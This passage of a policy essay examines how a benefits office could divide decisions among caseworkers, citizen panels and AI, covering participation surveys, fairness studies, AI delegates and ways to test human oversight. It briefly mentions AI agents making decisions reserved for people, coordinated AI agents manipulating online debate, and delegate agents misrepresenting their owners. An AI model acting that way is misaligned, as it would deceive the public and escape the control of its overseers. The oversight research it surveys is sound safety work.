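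Predictions are harder to understand. A claimant cannot work out on her own why a complex model rates her as likely to commit fraud, and any explanation the model gives may be wrong. Auditors with access to the system can find out which facts affect the result in the cases they test, but they may not learn how the model works.

Caseworkers can understand the files they handle, but they will finish fewer of them as a result. With AI's help, mathematicians and scientists can understand some of what AI discovers, but studying those results in depth means they can only verify others.

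An office that can't pay to test a complex model shouldn't use it to accuse people of fraud. The office could instead use a model simple enough for people to understand, or have a caseworker investigate without a model's score.

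## Can democratic participation carry the decisions left to it?

Someone has to decide how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, no matter how the benefits office divides its work between caseworkers and software. Under all the main positions, the public or its representatives make that choice, not the software. This helps only if people want to make it and have a workable way of doing so.

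### What people say they want

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in governing technology, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It asked how they would most like community decisions to be handled. An AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide was the choice of 49.7 per cent, while 8.4 per cent chose a human deciding on their behalf and 3.7 per cent chose an AI doing so.

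People were more willing to hand over parts of the work. About 30.6 per cent would be comfortable letting AI generate their arguments and 26.6 per cent would let it represent those arguments, but only 9.5 per cent would let it attend a meeting in their place. Even assuming AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 per cent said the same of setting a criminal sentence.

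The survey isn't nationally representative. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 per cent of participants were under 35. "Community decisions" could also mean anything from building a playground to setting a tax.

Answers depend heavily on the question. In the same round, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. In an earlier round, which asked about local elected representatives, 58 per cent agreed, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to tell whether opinion shifted. People can also think that an AI would decide better and still not want it to decide.

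People who want a say in decisions may not take part. A third of respondents would rather have an AI apply existing rules quickly than have a longer meeting in person. Almost half said one of the main barriers to having a say was that their view would change nothing. About 77 per cent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household. People often overestimate what they will do, but the benefits office could test this by sending such a report to half the people it invites.

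### Do AI decisions seem less fair?

People may accept a rule and still object when a machine applies it to them. That objection may make them less likely to comply, since people obey the law partly because they consider it fair.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), 1,710 Americans read a story about a man who was refused a refund for a camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The decision was made by either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. The story also varied in whether the man got a hearing and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Readers rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58 points.

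In that second experiment, a hearing raised the ratings by about 0.29 points and understandable reasoning by about 0.30. But both improvements helped human judges roughly as much as the algorithm, so the gap remained when both had them. It closed when the algorithm's procedure had an improvement that the human's lacked. Since the two improvements add up to about 0.58, an AI that hears John and reasons understandably should seem roughly as fair as a human who does neither. A realistic example is a caseworker who refuses a claim in four minutes without speaking to the claimant.

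An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred the human mainly because they expected the human to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they thought John would feel heard. If so, the gap may shrink as people see accurate systems at work, but the Global Dialogues answers on sentencing suggest otherwise, since most people rejected an AI even when told to assume it was more accurate. The experiments took place in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot.

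*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, found that the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

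The benefits office could therefore make its refusals seem fairer by having someone sign them without reading them. Public satisfaction is poor evidence that review works, so the office would still need to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

### Six levels of public power

An institution can consult the public without giving it any power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes six levels by how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. The levels are meant mainly for AI companies and regulators, but they also fit the benefits office, which might ask a panel of randomly chosen citizens how to weigh wrongful refusals against wrongful payments.

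| Level | What the democratic process does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing. The authority decides alone | The director sets the ratio |
| 1 | Informs the authority, when the authority chooses to ask | The panel gives advice and the director decides what to do with it |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel sets a ratio of three to one, and the director can veto it only on published grounds |
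| 3 | Makes a decision the authority can't veto | The office must use the panel's ratio if that is feasible |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | A panel must meet whenever the office replaces its system |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes happen, with checks between different bodies | Citizens' bodies decide when panels meet and how to choose their members |

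The step from Level 1 to Level 2 resembles the step from approval to veto in the older scale of automation, except that here the authority gives up approval and keeps a veto over the panel's decision. If the director does nothing, the panel's report has no effect at Level 1, but its ratio takes effect at Level 2. Green's proposal that the public must approve high-stakes systems before agencies use them would come close to Level 4 if such panels gave the approval, because an agency couldn't choose whether to ask them.

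A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority bound to a bad process could have to follow a bad decision. They would also ask whether the participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate, whether the authority can legally and technically commit itself, and whether the wider public knows about the process and accepts it.

They see a stronger case for public involvement when a decision affects outsiders, those people can't easily opt out, and the effects justify the effort of asking them, though they don't list which decisions belong to the public. The ratio of refusals to payments meets all three conditions, while the layout of the office's website probably doesn't.

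### What companies asked, and what they did with the answers

Meta has held several Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) analyses one in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed in small groups how AI chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations as long as users knew about it. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a third forum took place in October 2024, as companies were moving from chatbots to AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that Cohere, Oracle and PayPal have since joined Meta in a wider forum on how agents should act.

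Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums, which are representative of the public, at Level 1 because they only inform the company's choices. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 for its binding rulings on whether individual posts should stay up, but it was not designed to represent the public.

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles and trained a research model on the result. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and was about as capable.

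According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. They rate the exercise at Level 1 too, though it could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject what the public wrote.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, an AI system designed to help people agree and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write down their opinions, a language model drafts statements for the whole group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them. The members criticise the winning draft, and the model revises it. In a large British experiment, in which the statements were not binding, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.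 That advantage is modest, but the machine could work with thousands of groups at once.

A statement that everyone likes may also settle very little. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, compared ten ways of turning many opinions into one statement, using AI models as judges. The method that best represented participants produced statements that scored about 2 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A method that told a model to be specific scored between 3 and 4, but one of the two judges found its statements much less representative. For example, a panel might agree that the benefits office should be "fair and prompt" but split over whether wrongly refusing a claim is three or ten times as bad as wrongly paying one.

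### Governments that ask with AI's help

In early 2025 the government of Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for Bowling Green, its largest city, over the next 25 years. People posted short ideas online and voted on other people's, and AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit helped sort and summarise the ideas. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes. The same year, the Scottish Government used a British government AI tool called Consult to sort more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic treatments such as lip fillers. Officials checked its results and found they closely matched their own.

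IE University describes cities and citizens' assemblies across Europe that use AI to turn large amounts of public input into usable collective decisions. The Kentucky and Scottish exercises were both at Level 1. AI made it easier to listen to people, but nobody had to act on what they said.

Whoever sorts the responses also gains influence over what officials hear. If 2,000 claimants write to the benefits office and the software files their letters under "delays" and "payment amounts", officials might not learn that thirty of them complained that deaf people can't use the phone line. The office could publish each response, with the writer's consent, next to the label the software gave it, so that people could see how theirs was sorted.

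In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) go further and want participants to be able to question the AI tools they use and change how those tools work, an approach they call democracy-in-the-loop. They tried it in four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024, adding interruptions that made people slow down and examine the software's assumptions. This gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive, so the approach suits a panel setting a rule better than a consultation with thousands of replies.

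### Enough speed and enough people

The public can set limits on AI agents in advance, even though, as Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) point out in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, the agents act much faster than people can oversee them. For example, a ratio that a panel chooses in March can apply to every claim until the next panel revises it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 agencies, each with ten such choices that need review every three years, or about 333 questions a year in total. If everyone voted on everything, each citizen would face nearly one question a day. If a random panel of 51 people spent four days on each question instead, about 17,000 people would serve each year. In a country with 50 million adults, a person could expect to serve about once in 3,000 years. At £200,000 a panel, the programme would cost about £67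 million a year.

Small panels can get the public's view wrong by chance. If 55 per cent of citizens would favour a rule after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 51 would vote against it about 24 per cent of the time. With 501 members, that falls to about 1 per cent. If 65 per cent would favour the rule, a panel of 51 would also be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, so an agency could keep its large panels for questions on which people are closely divided.

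Giving everyone an equal chance of selection can also exclude the people a decision affects most. If the benefits office's 100,000 claims came from 100,000 different people out of those 50 million adults, nine in ten panels would include no claimants. Ohren and colleagues describe a similar problem at the Global Assembly, where an algorithm meant to make selection fair excluded people from Pacific Island states, which climate change threatens severely. Reserving seats for claimants would solve the office's problem, but a selection algorithm can't determine how many to reserve, because that is a political choice.

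People can also decline to take part, and using AI may change who does. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks in running a public discussion, and randomly said that either AI or humans would do each one. When AI did the task, people were less interested in taking part, by 0.30 points against an average rating of 3.95, and expected a worse discussion. They particularly disliked AI summarising contributions and combining opinions, the jobs researchers most want to give it. They minded much less if it checked facts.

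The effect was small on average but varied from person to person. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance, while those worried about its risks showed more. A panel on how the benefits office should use AI could therefore lose some of the sceptics it most needs to hear from.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that their result conflicts with the favourable reactions to the Habermas Machine. One explanation is that the Germans only read about AI, whereas the British participants used it. Using it may win people over, but they have to decide whether to attend before they have tried it. The Global Dialogues respondents also preferred AI to human help on every type of decision the organisers reported. On spending local taxes, for example, 47.8 per cent preferred AI and 28.0 per cent preferred a human. But the respondents were younger and more often online than most people,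 and the question was about help with their own decisions, not about who should run the discussion. The benefits office could have people lead and summarise its panels, and offer AI to any member who wants help with the documents.

### Delegates that speak for citizens

Panels leave nearly everyone out, so some researchers would let every citizen take part through an AI agent. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an agent that examines every bill and votes according to its owner's preferences. Such an agent could handle 333 questions a year without taking any of its owner's time.

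Low and colleagues have put a version of this idea into practice on a public website, Habermolt. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user chooses, the agent joins debates for which it judges it has enough information and writes an opinion in the user's name. The agents also propose group statements and rank them to find a winner. Users can change anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

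The opinions that agents wrote unprompted were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview, where 1 is the closest possible match. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, although almost all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. The language model may be filling gaps with stock answers that don't reflect the user's views. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may already have stronger views.

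Only eight of the 91 people whose agents the site hosted had ever revised one of their agent's opinions. The figures don't show whether the others were satisfied or never looked. Users can only veto what their agents write, which doesn't protect those who aren't watching. Even when a user corrects an agent's notes, the opinions it has already given in similar debates don't change.

Mistakes like these could change results if delegates voted. Suppose delegates favour a bill by 51 per cent to 49, and most of them run on the same model. An update that moved 2 per cent of all delegates from yes to no would reverse the result, and hardly any of their owners would notice.

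Delegates also bypass the part of politics in which people change their minds. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their users are absent for most of the discussion. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a book review on Schneier on Security, argues more broadly that people form their preferences in the process of governing. An agent may have recorded that a taxpayer wanted stricter benefit checks last year, but it can't determine what she would think after an hour with a family that lost its home over a missing payslip.

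*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express their own views and understand one another's, rather than speak for them. It also discusses liquid democracy, an older system in which people can delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can delegate it again. Participants struggle to judge potential delegates, and a few people end up with much of the influence. If the delegates were AI, that influence could go to the few companies that make the models.

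Sorota warns in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that people are already used to voting every few years and leaving daily decisions to others, which makes it easier to leave those decisions to AI. But this habit is also the best argument for delegates, because even an imperfect one might give a voice to someone who works two jobs and never attends a meeting.

A more cautious agent could pick out the few decisions each year that would most affect its owner, explain them and ask her to vote. Where agents vote instead, the organisers could ask randomly chosen owners to study a question and decide for themselves, then compare their answers with their agents' votes. They should also record whether fewer people come to meetings after the agents are introduced. If so, the agents may be replacing the participation they were meant to extend.

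### Could more democracy make manipulation easier?

Kulveit and colleagues say it is unclear whether direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long term, because it could expose the state to whatever distorts the public's wishes.

They call this danger cultural misalignment, which is broader than propaganda because a culture can drift away from what is good for its members without anyone planning it. Suppose millions of people come to love AI companions, and the companies that make these companions earn more the longer people talk to them. The users might sincerely vote to subsidise the companions and to stop regulators from limiting them, even if nobody had lied to them. A fair vote would then carry out their wishes.

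Deliberate manipulation is easier to guard against. Almeida and colleagues cite a warning in *Science* that coordinated groups of AI agents can manipulate online debate at scale. An open consultation like Bowling Green's is an obvious target, because 2,000 convincing fake accounts alongside 8,000 real residents would make up a fifth of the participants. A panel that invites randomly chosen people and checks their identities largely avoids this problem, though it can't undo the influence of what they have seen on screens over the previous ten years.

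The objection is strongest against instant votes by the whole public. Panel members hear evidence from several sides, and nobody can target them before the draw. Once they meet, though, 51 people are much easier to bribe or lobby than a whole electorate. The objection also applies to elected parliaments, since the same culture shapes the voters who choose them, but parliaments usually act more slowly, which gives a passing enthusiasm time to fade.

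Panels could build in a similar delay. The benefits office might change its ratio only if a second panel, drawn six months later, agreed with the first. If 55 per cent of informed citizens opposed the change, two panels of 51 would both wrongly approve it less than 6 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for one panel. But if 55 per cent supported it, at least one of the two panels would block it about 42 per cent of the time. The delay would do little to guard against slow cultural drift, which would affect both panels.

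Even a well-designed panel needs someone to enforce its decisions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that governments listen partly because they need their citizens' work and cooperation, a government that no longer needed either could promise Level 3 and then ignore the panel's decisions. Parliament could reduce that risk by writing the panel's authority into law, so that a claimant refused under the wrong ratio could take the office to court.

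## How an institution could sort its decisions

Once Parliament or a citizens' panel has settled how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment, the director of the benefits office still has to choose which decisions caseworkers should make, which they should approve and which they should leave to the system. Most published frameworks match the amount of human involvement to the risk. That is a sensible start, but the risk of a decision doesn't show whether a person would make it better than the system would.

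### Matching people to risk

*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) rates each use of AI on how much it influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A clinic's appointment system has medium influence and low consequences, so staff only watch for anomalies. A model that predicts which students will struggle has high influence and medium consequences, so a teacher or counsellor checks its predictions before acting. AI used for bank loans rates high on both, so a loan officer makes the final decision.

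*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) also uses three levels. AI decides routine matters such as basic customer support, proposes decisions under human supervision in areas such as content moderation, and only assists people in high-risk work such as surgery. Canada's impact levels follow similar reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends general monitoring of a system, with individual approval for decisions that are above a certain value or affect vulnerable people. Under that approach, the benefits office might require a signature whenever a claimant has received an eviction notice.

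The weakness of these schemes is that reviewers are no better at catching mistakes when the stakes are high. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić would require human confirmation, or even stricter human authority, when a self-driving car acts to avoid a collision, but the car would crash before anyone could confirm the action.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes how the automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake could be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles the safest 60 per cent, such as password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. People handle the remaining 10 per cent, including security changes,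 without the agent.

But a person who can review a decision may still add little. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were small and didn't measure which approach caught more errors.

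Gaube and colleagues list two open questions in research on oversight: when it is reasonable to make people responsible for overseeing a system, and what to do when they can't oversee it meaningfully. An institution needs at least a provisional answer to both before it assigns anyone to sign off on decisions.

### Six tests for a decision

The director could ask six questions about each kind of decision:

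1. *Does it set aims or apply them?* Data can't settle aims, so people answerable to the public should. Comparing a payslip with an income limit only applies a choice they have already made.
2. *Can the office undo it?* If the office can fully correct a mistake next week, an appeal may be enough protection. If a family could lose its home in the meantime, someone or something has to catch the mistake first.
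3. *Does a person know something relevant that the system doesn't?* A caseworker who phones a claimant may learn that her payslips are missing because her employer went bankrupt. Without such knowledge, she has little to add.
4. *Does it use force or concentrate power?* If so, people's ability to refuse is a safeguard in itself, and an order affecting thousands of people should need several officials.
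5. *Is there time for a person to act?* *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing the typical review time with the time available. If a competent reviewer would need longer, limits set in advance are a better control than a queue for approval. The office should also ask whether it could simply wait.
6. *Can those affected understand and challenge it?* If so, claimants can find some of the mistakes that caseworkers miss.

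The answers point to one of four outcomes.

If a decision sets aims, people should make it, though they can use the system's forecasts.

A person should have to approve a decision if it uses force, concentrates power, or could do serious harm before an appeal. That person needs enough time and knowledge to disagree, and must be free to refuse.

The system can decide within limits if the office can undo the system's mistakes and claimants can challenge them. The office should then check a random sample of decisions and let claimants appeal to a human. Limits are also the best available control when waiting for a person would do more harm than the system's mistakes, as with emergency braking.

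The office shouldn't use the system at all if it could make a seriously harmful mistake that neither a reviewer nor the person affected could find. Caseworkers would then have to make those decisions without it, or the office would have to stop making them.

The law may already exclude some of these outcomes, for example by forbidding the office to automate a refusal. Within the law, the benefits office might sort six of its decisions like this:

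| Decision | Outcome | Main reason | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting eligibility rules | People decide | The rules set the aims of the benefit | Parliament decides, and may use the system's forecasts |
| Adopting or changing the system | People decide | This choice affects every later claim | The office publishes error rates with and without the system, and a named person answers for every change |
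| Routine renewals | The system decides within limits, with sampling and human appeal | The office can correct mistakes, and claimants can check the facts | The system may continue a payment but not cut or stop it |
| Refusals | A person must approve | A family could lose its home before an appeal | The caseworker sees the evidence, can contact the claimant and has time to do both |
| Fraud accusations | The office may not use the system to accuse | A risk score isn't evidence of what this claimant did | A caseworker investigates and decides |
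| Emergency payment freezes | A person must approve | A family may need the money that day | The system may hold a payment for one working day, and several officials must approve any freeze on a group |

### When a freeze is an emergency

Payment freezes are hard to classify because an office can easily mistake its own wish to act quickly for an emergency. In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, used Home Office travel records to look for parents who had moved abroad and lost their right to Child Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, immediately suspending each family's payments and writing to ask for proof that they lived in Britain. This was data matching, but an AI-driven office could easily follow the same sequence.

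The auditors estimate that 38 per cent of the cases were ineligible. Another 59 per cent either proved eligible or left the scheme after HMRC checked payroll records. The travel data recorded people's plans, which they sometimes cancelled. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one family who lost their payments after their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

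An earlier pilot had included a useful human check. Before contacting anyone, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the parent still worked in Britain, which removed 12 per cent of the matches. HMRC had to use temporary staff for the larger rollout, decided the check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. People with information missing from the travel data were therefore no longer involved early enough to prevent harm.

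When HMRC resumed opening new cases in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended payments, which suggests that the original freezes weren't emergencies.

Waiting a month before stopping suspect payments costs money. Suppose the benefits office suspects 100 claims worth £600 a month each, and 40 turn out to be ineligible. A month's notice costs up to £24,000 in wrong payments, some of which the office may recover. That is at most £400 for each of the 60 entitled families who would otherwise go a month without rent money.

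In a real emergency, such as a criminal changing hundreds of claimants' bank details overnight, the system could hold those payments for one working day without asking anyone, since the money might be gone by morning. After that, the hold should end unless an official extends it. IMDA recommends blocking an agent's action by default if no human supervisor is available. Here the action is the hold, so the office should pay the money into the claimants' previous bank accounts.

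### The other rows

The HMRC case also shows why changing a system belongs in the same row as adopting it. Nobody had overall responsibility for the scheme, and operational staff decided to move the payroll check without a formal assessment of the risks. A director who approves a system should also have to approve the later removal of any of its safeguards.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) urges US states to ask whether they should use AI at all before asking how. It argues that too many leaders accept AI's supposed benefits at face value. Adoption becomes hard to reverse once the office has let its experienced caseworkers go, so the director should start by using AI on a few claims and keep enough staff to return to paper.

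The main danger in routine renewals is a small mistake that lasts. If the system overpays a family by £20 a week for a year, the family could end up owing £1,040. Checking income every three months would keep the debt to about £260. If a check suggests that a payment should fall or stop, the case is no longer a routine renewal and goes to a caseworker.

Refusals vary more in how much a caseworker can add. If a claimant's payslips clearly show that she earns £500 a month over the limit, the caseworker may have nothing to add. A caseworker is more likely to help if the claimant is self-employed or asks for an exception because of hardship. If tests showed that a caseworker's approval didn't improve clear-cut refusals, the office could let the system make those alone, provided that appeals were heard soon enough to prevent an eviction.

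A system that is kept out of fraud accusations can still show investigators useful records. It may show a caseworker that a claimant's stated rent differs from the rent in her tenancy agreement, a discrepancy the caseworker can check and the claimant can explain. It must not tell the caseworker that the claimant is 83 per cent likely to be dishonest, because the caseworker cannot check an unexplained score like those in the Dutch benefits affair.

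### Where the positions disagree

The main positions agree that people should set the eligibility rules and decide whether to adopt the system. They disagree most about refusals.

People who would reserve serious decisions for humans would want a caseworker to reach her own conclusion, not just approve the system's. Liu and Xu hold that people must keep final authority over crucial choices, especially those concerning life, safety and social justice. A refusal that could make a family homeless plausibly counts as such a choice. Huq thinks the system should decide alone if it makes better decisions than caseworkers, and that the office should hear appeals only if reviewers correct more errors than they add. Green wouldn't accept caseworkers' approval as a safeguard until the office had shown that it worked. If understandability matters most, the system might refuse claims by itself as long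 as each claimant could check the rule and the evidence.

Measuring how well caseworkers review refusals could settle much of the disagreement between Huq and Green. But it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a family losing its rent money is owed a person who will answer for the decision. The table lists refusals as needing approval because a wrongful one can quickly do lasting harm, but that justifies keeping reviewers only while they prevent such harm.

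A serious objection to the ban on automated fraud accusations is that it could harm innocent people. If a well-tested system would falsely accuse 50 people a year and caseworkers would falsely accuse 150, the ban exposes 100 more innocent people to accusation each year. Someone who cares mainly about good decisions should then want to lift it. But the test would have to show that the system relied on evidence of what each claimant did, not on her resemblance to people who had cheated. Those who think that only a person can properly judge someone's conduct would keep the ban anyway.

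The rule that several officials must approve a payment freeze on a group rests on Kulveit and colleagues' argument about power. If accuracy were the only goal, the extra signatures would be a waste.

Routine renewals cause the least disagreement. Someone worried about the combined effect of many agencies automating such work could accept automatic renewals and still want the office to keep a minimum number of caseworkers, who could do the sampling and hear appeals.

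### Checking whether an assignment works

The simplest measure is how often reviewers override the system. IMDA warns that a low override rate may mean people are approving decisions without thinking, and that very fast responses may signal fatigue. But the override rate will also be low if the system is rarely wrong, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares it with the system's measured error rate.

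Suppose a random sample suggests that 800 of the system's 20,000 recommended refusals are wrong. If caseworkers override 100, they have missed at least 700 errors. If they override 800, they may have caught all the errors or reversed 800 correct refusals, so the office also needs to check a sample of the overrides.

Planted errors measure more directly what reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples whose results the people running the test already know, alongside samples from real patients. The paper cautions that such tests probably overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid this by slipping mock samples into its examiners' routine casework (Undark, 2026). Between 2015 and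 2018, its analysts recognised only 51 of more than 900 mock cases as tests, so a careful institution can disguise its tests well. The benefits office should use invented claimants, so that a missed error doesn't hurt a real family.

Managers need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people. The companies would measure how often staff reject deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents, and report any case in which an agent made one of the reserved decisions itself. The benefits office could test its director with a proposal to save staff time by postponing a payroll check until after payments are frozen. If she signed it without asking how many entitled families would lose their payments, her approval wouldn't be much of a safeguard.

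The office should record when each real error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends noting whether a person reviewed an output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any defect was and when it was found. In the benefits office, a caseworker might find an error before the letter goes out, the family might find it on appeal, or nobody might find it until after an eviction. If the system's error rate stays the same but more errors are first found on appeal, caseworkers are probably catching fewer.

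Appeal results can mislead if the office looks only at those who appeal. Suppose the office wrongly refuses 800 families. Of all the families it refuses, 500 appeal and 200 of them win. The 40 per cent success rate doesn't show that another 600 families were entitled to money and didn't get it. To find out, the office would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

It should also measure how long people wait for a remedy. HMRC couldn't tell the auditors the average time it took to restore payments, because its statistics focused on compliance. It pointed out that complaints and compensation had stayed low, with £3,200 paid to 51 people by April 2026. But a parent who has spent weeks proving where she lives may not want to start another claim.

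Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the AI's action to an alert, from the alert to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one OpenAI incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A benefits office that recorded only how quickly staff opened complaints could miss a similar delay in restoring payments.

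Some of what makes review effective is harder to count. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected. An AI system that sounds certain may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion. The office could at least track how many of the recurring faults reported by caseworkers lead to a change in the system.

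All these measures assume that someone can say what the right answer was. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this assumption fails for general-purpose language models. A risk score has an error rate, but two summaries of the same hardship letter can both be accurate and still give a caseworker different impressions. Relins and Birks recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and pausing operational use of general-purpose models in policing until there is adequate evidence.

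The benefits office could still test for particular omissions, for instance by planting a letter that mentions an eviction date and checking whether the summary includes it. These tests would cover only the omissions somebody had thought of, so a caseworker deciding whether to refuse a claim should read the original letter.

The director should decide beforehand which results would change an assignment. For example, if caseworkers caught fewer than half of the planted wrongful refusals for two quarters in a row, she would have to give them more time or stop showing them the system's recommendations. Good results could justify giving the system more to do. HMRC limited its restarted scheme to 50 new cases a week, raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April 2026, and made further growth depend on the results of its monitoring.
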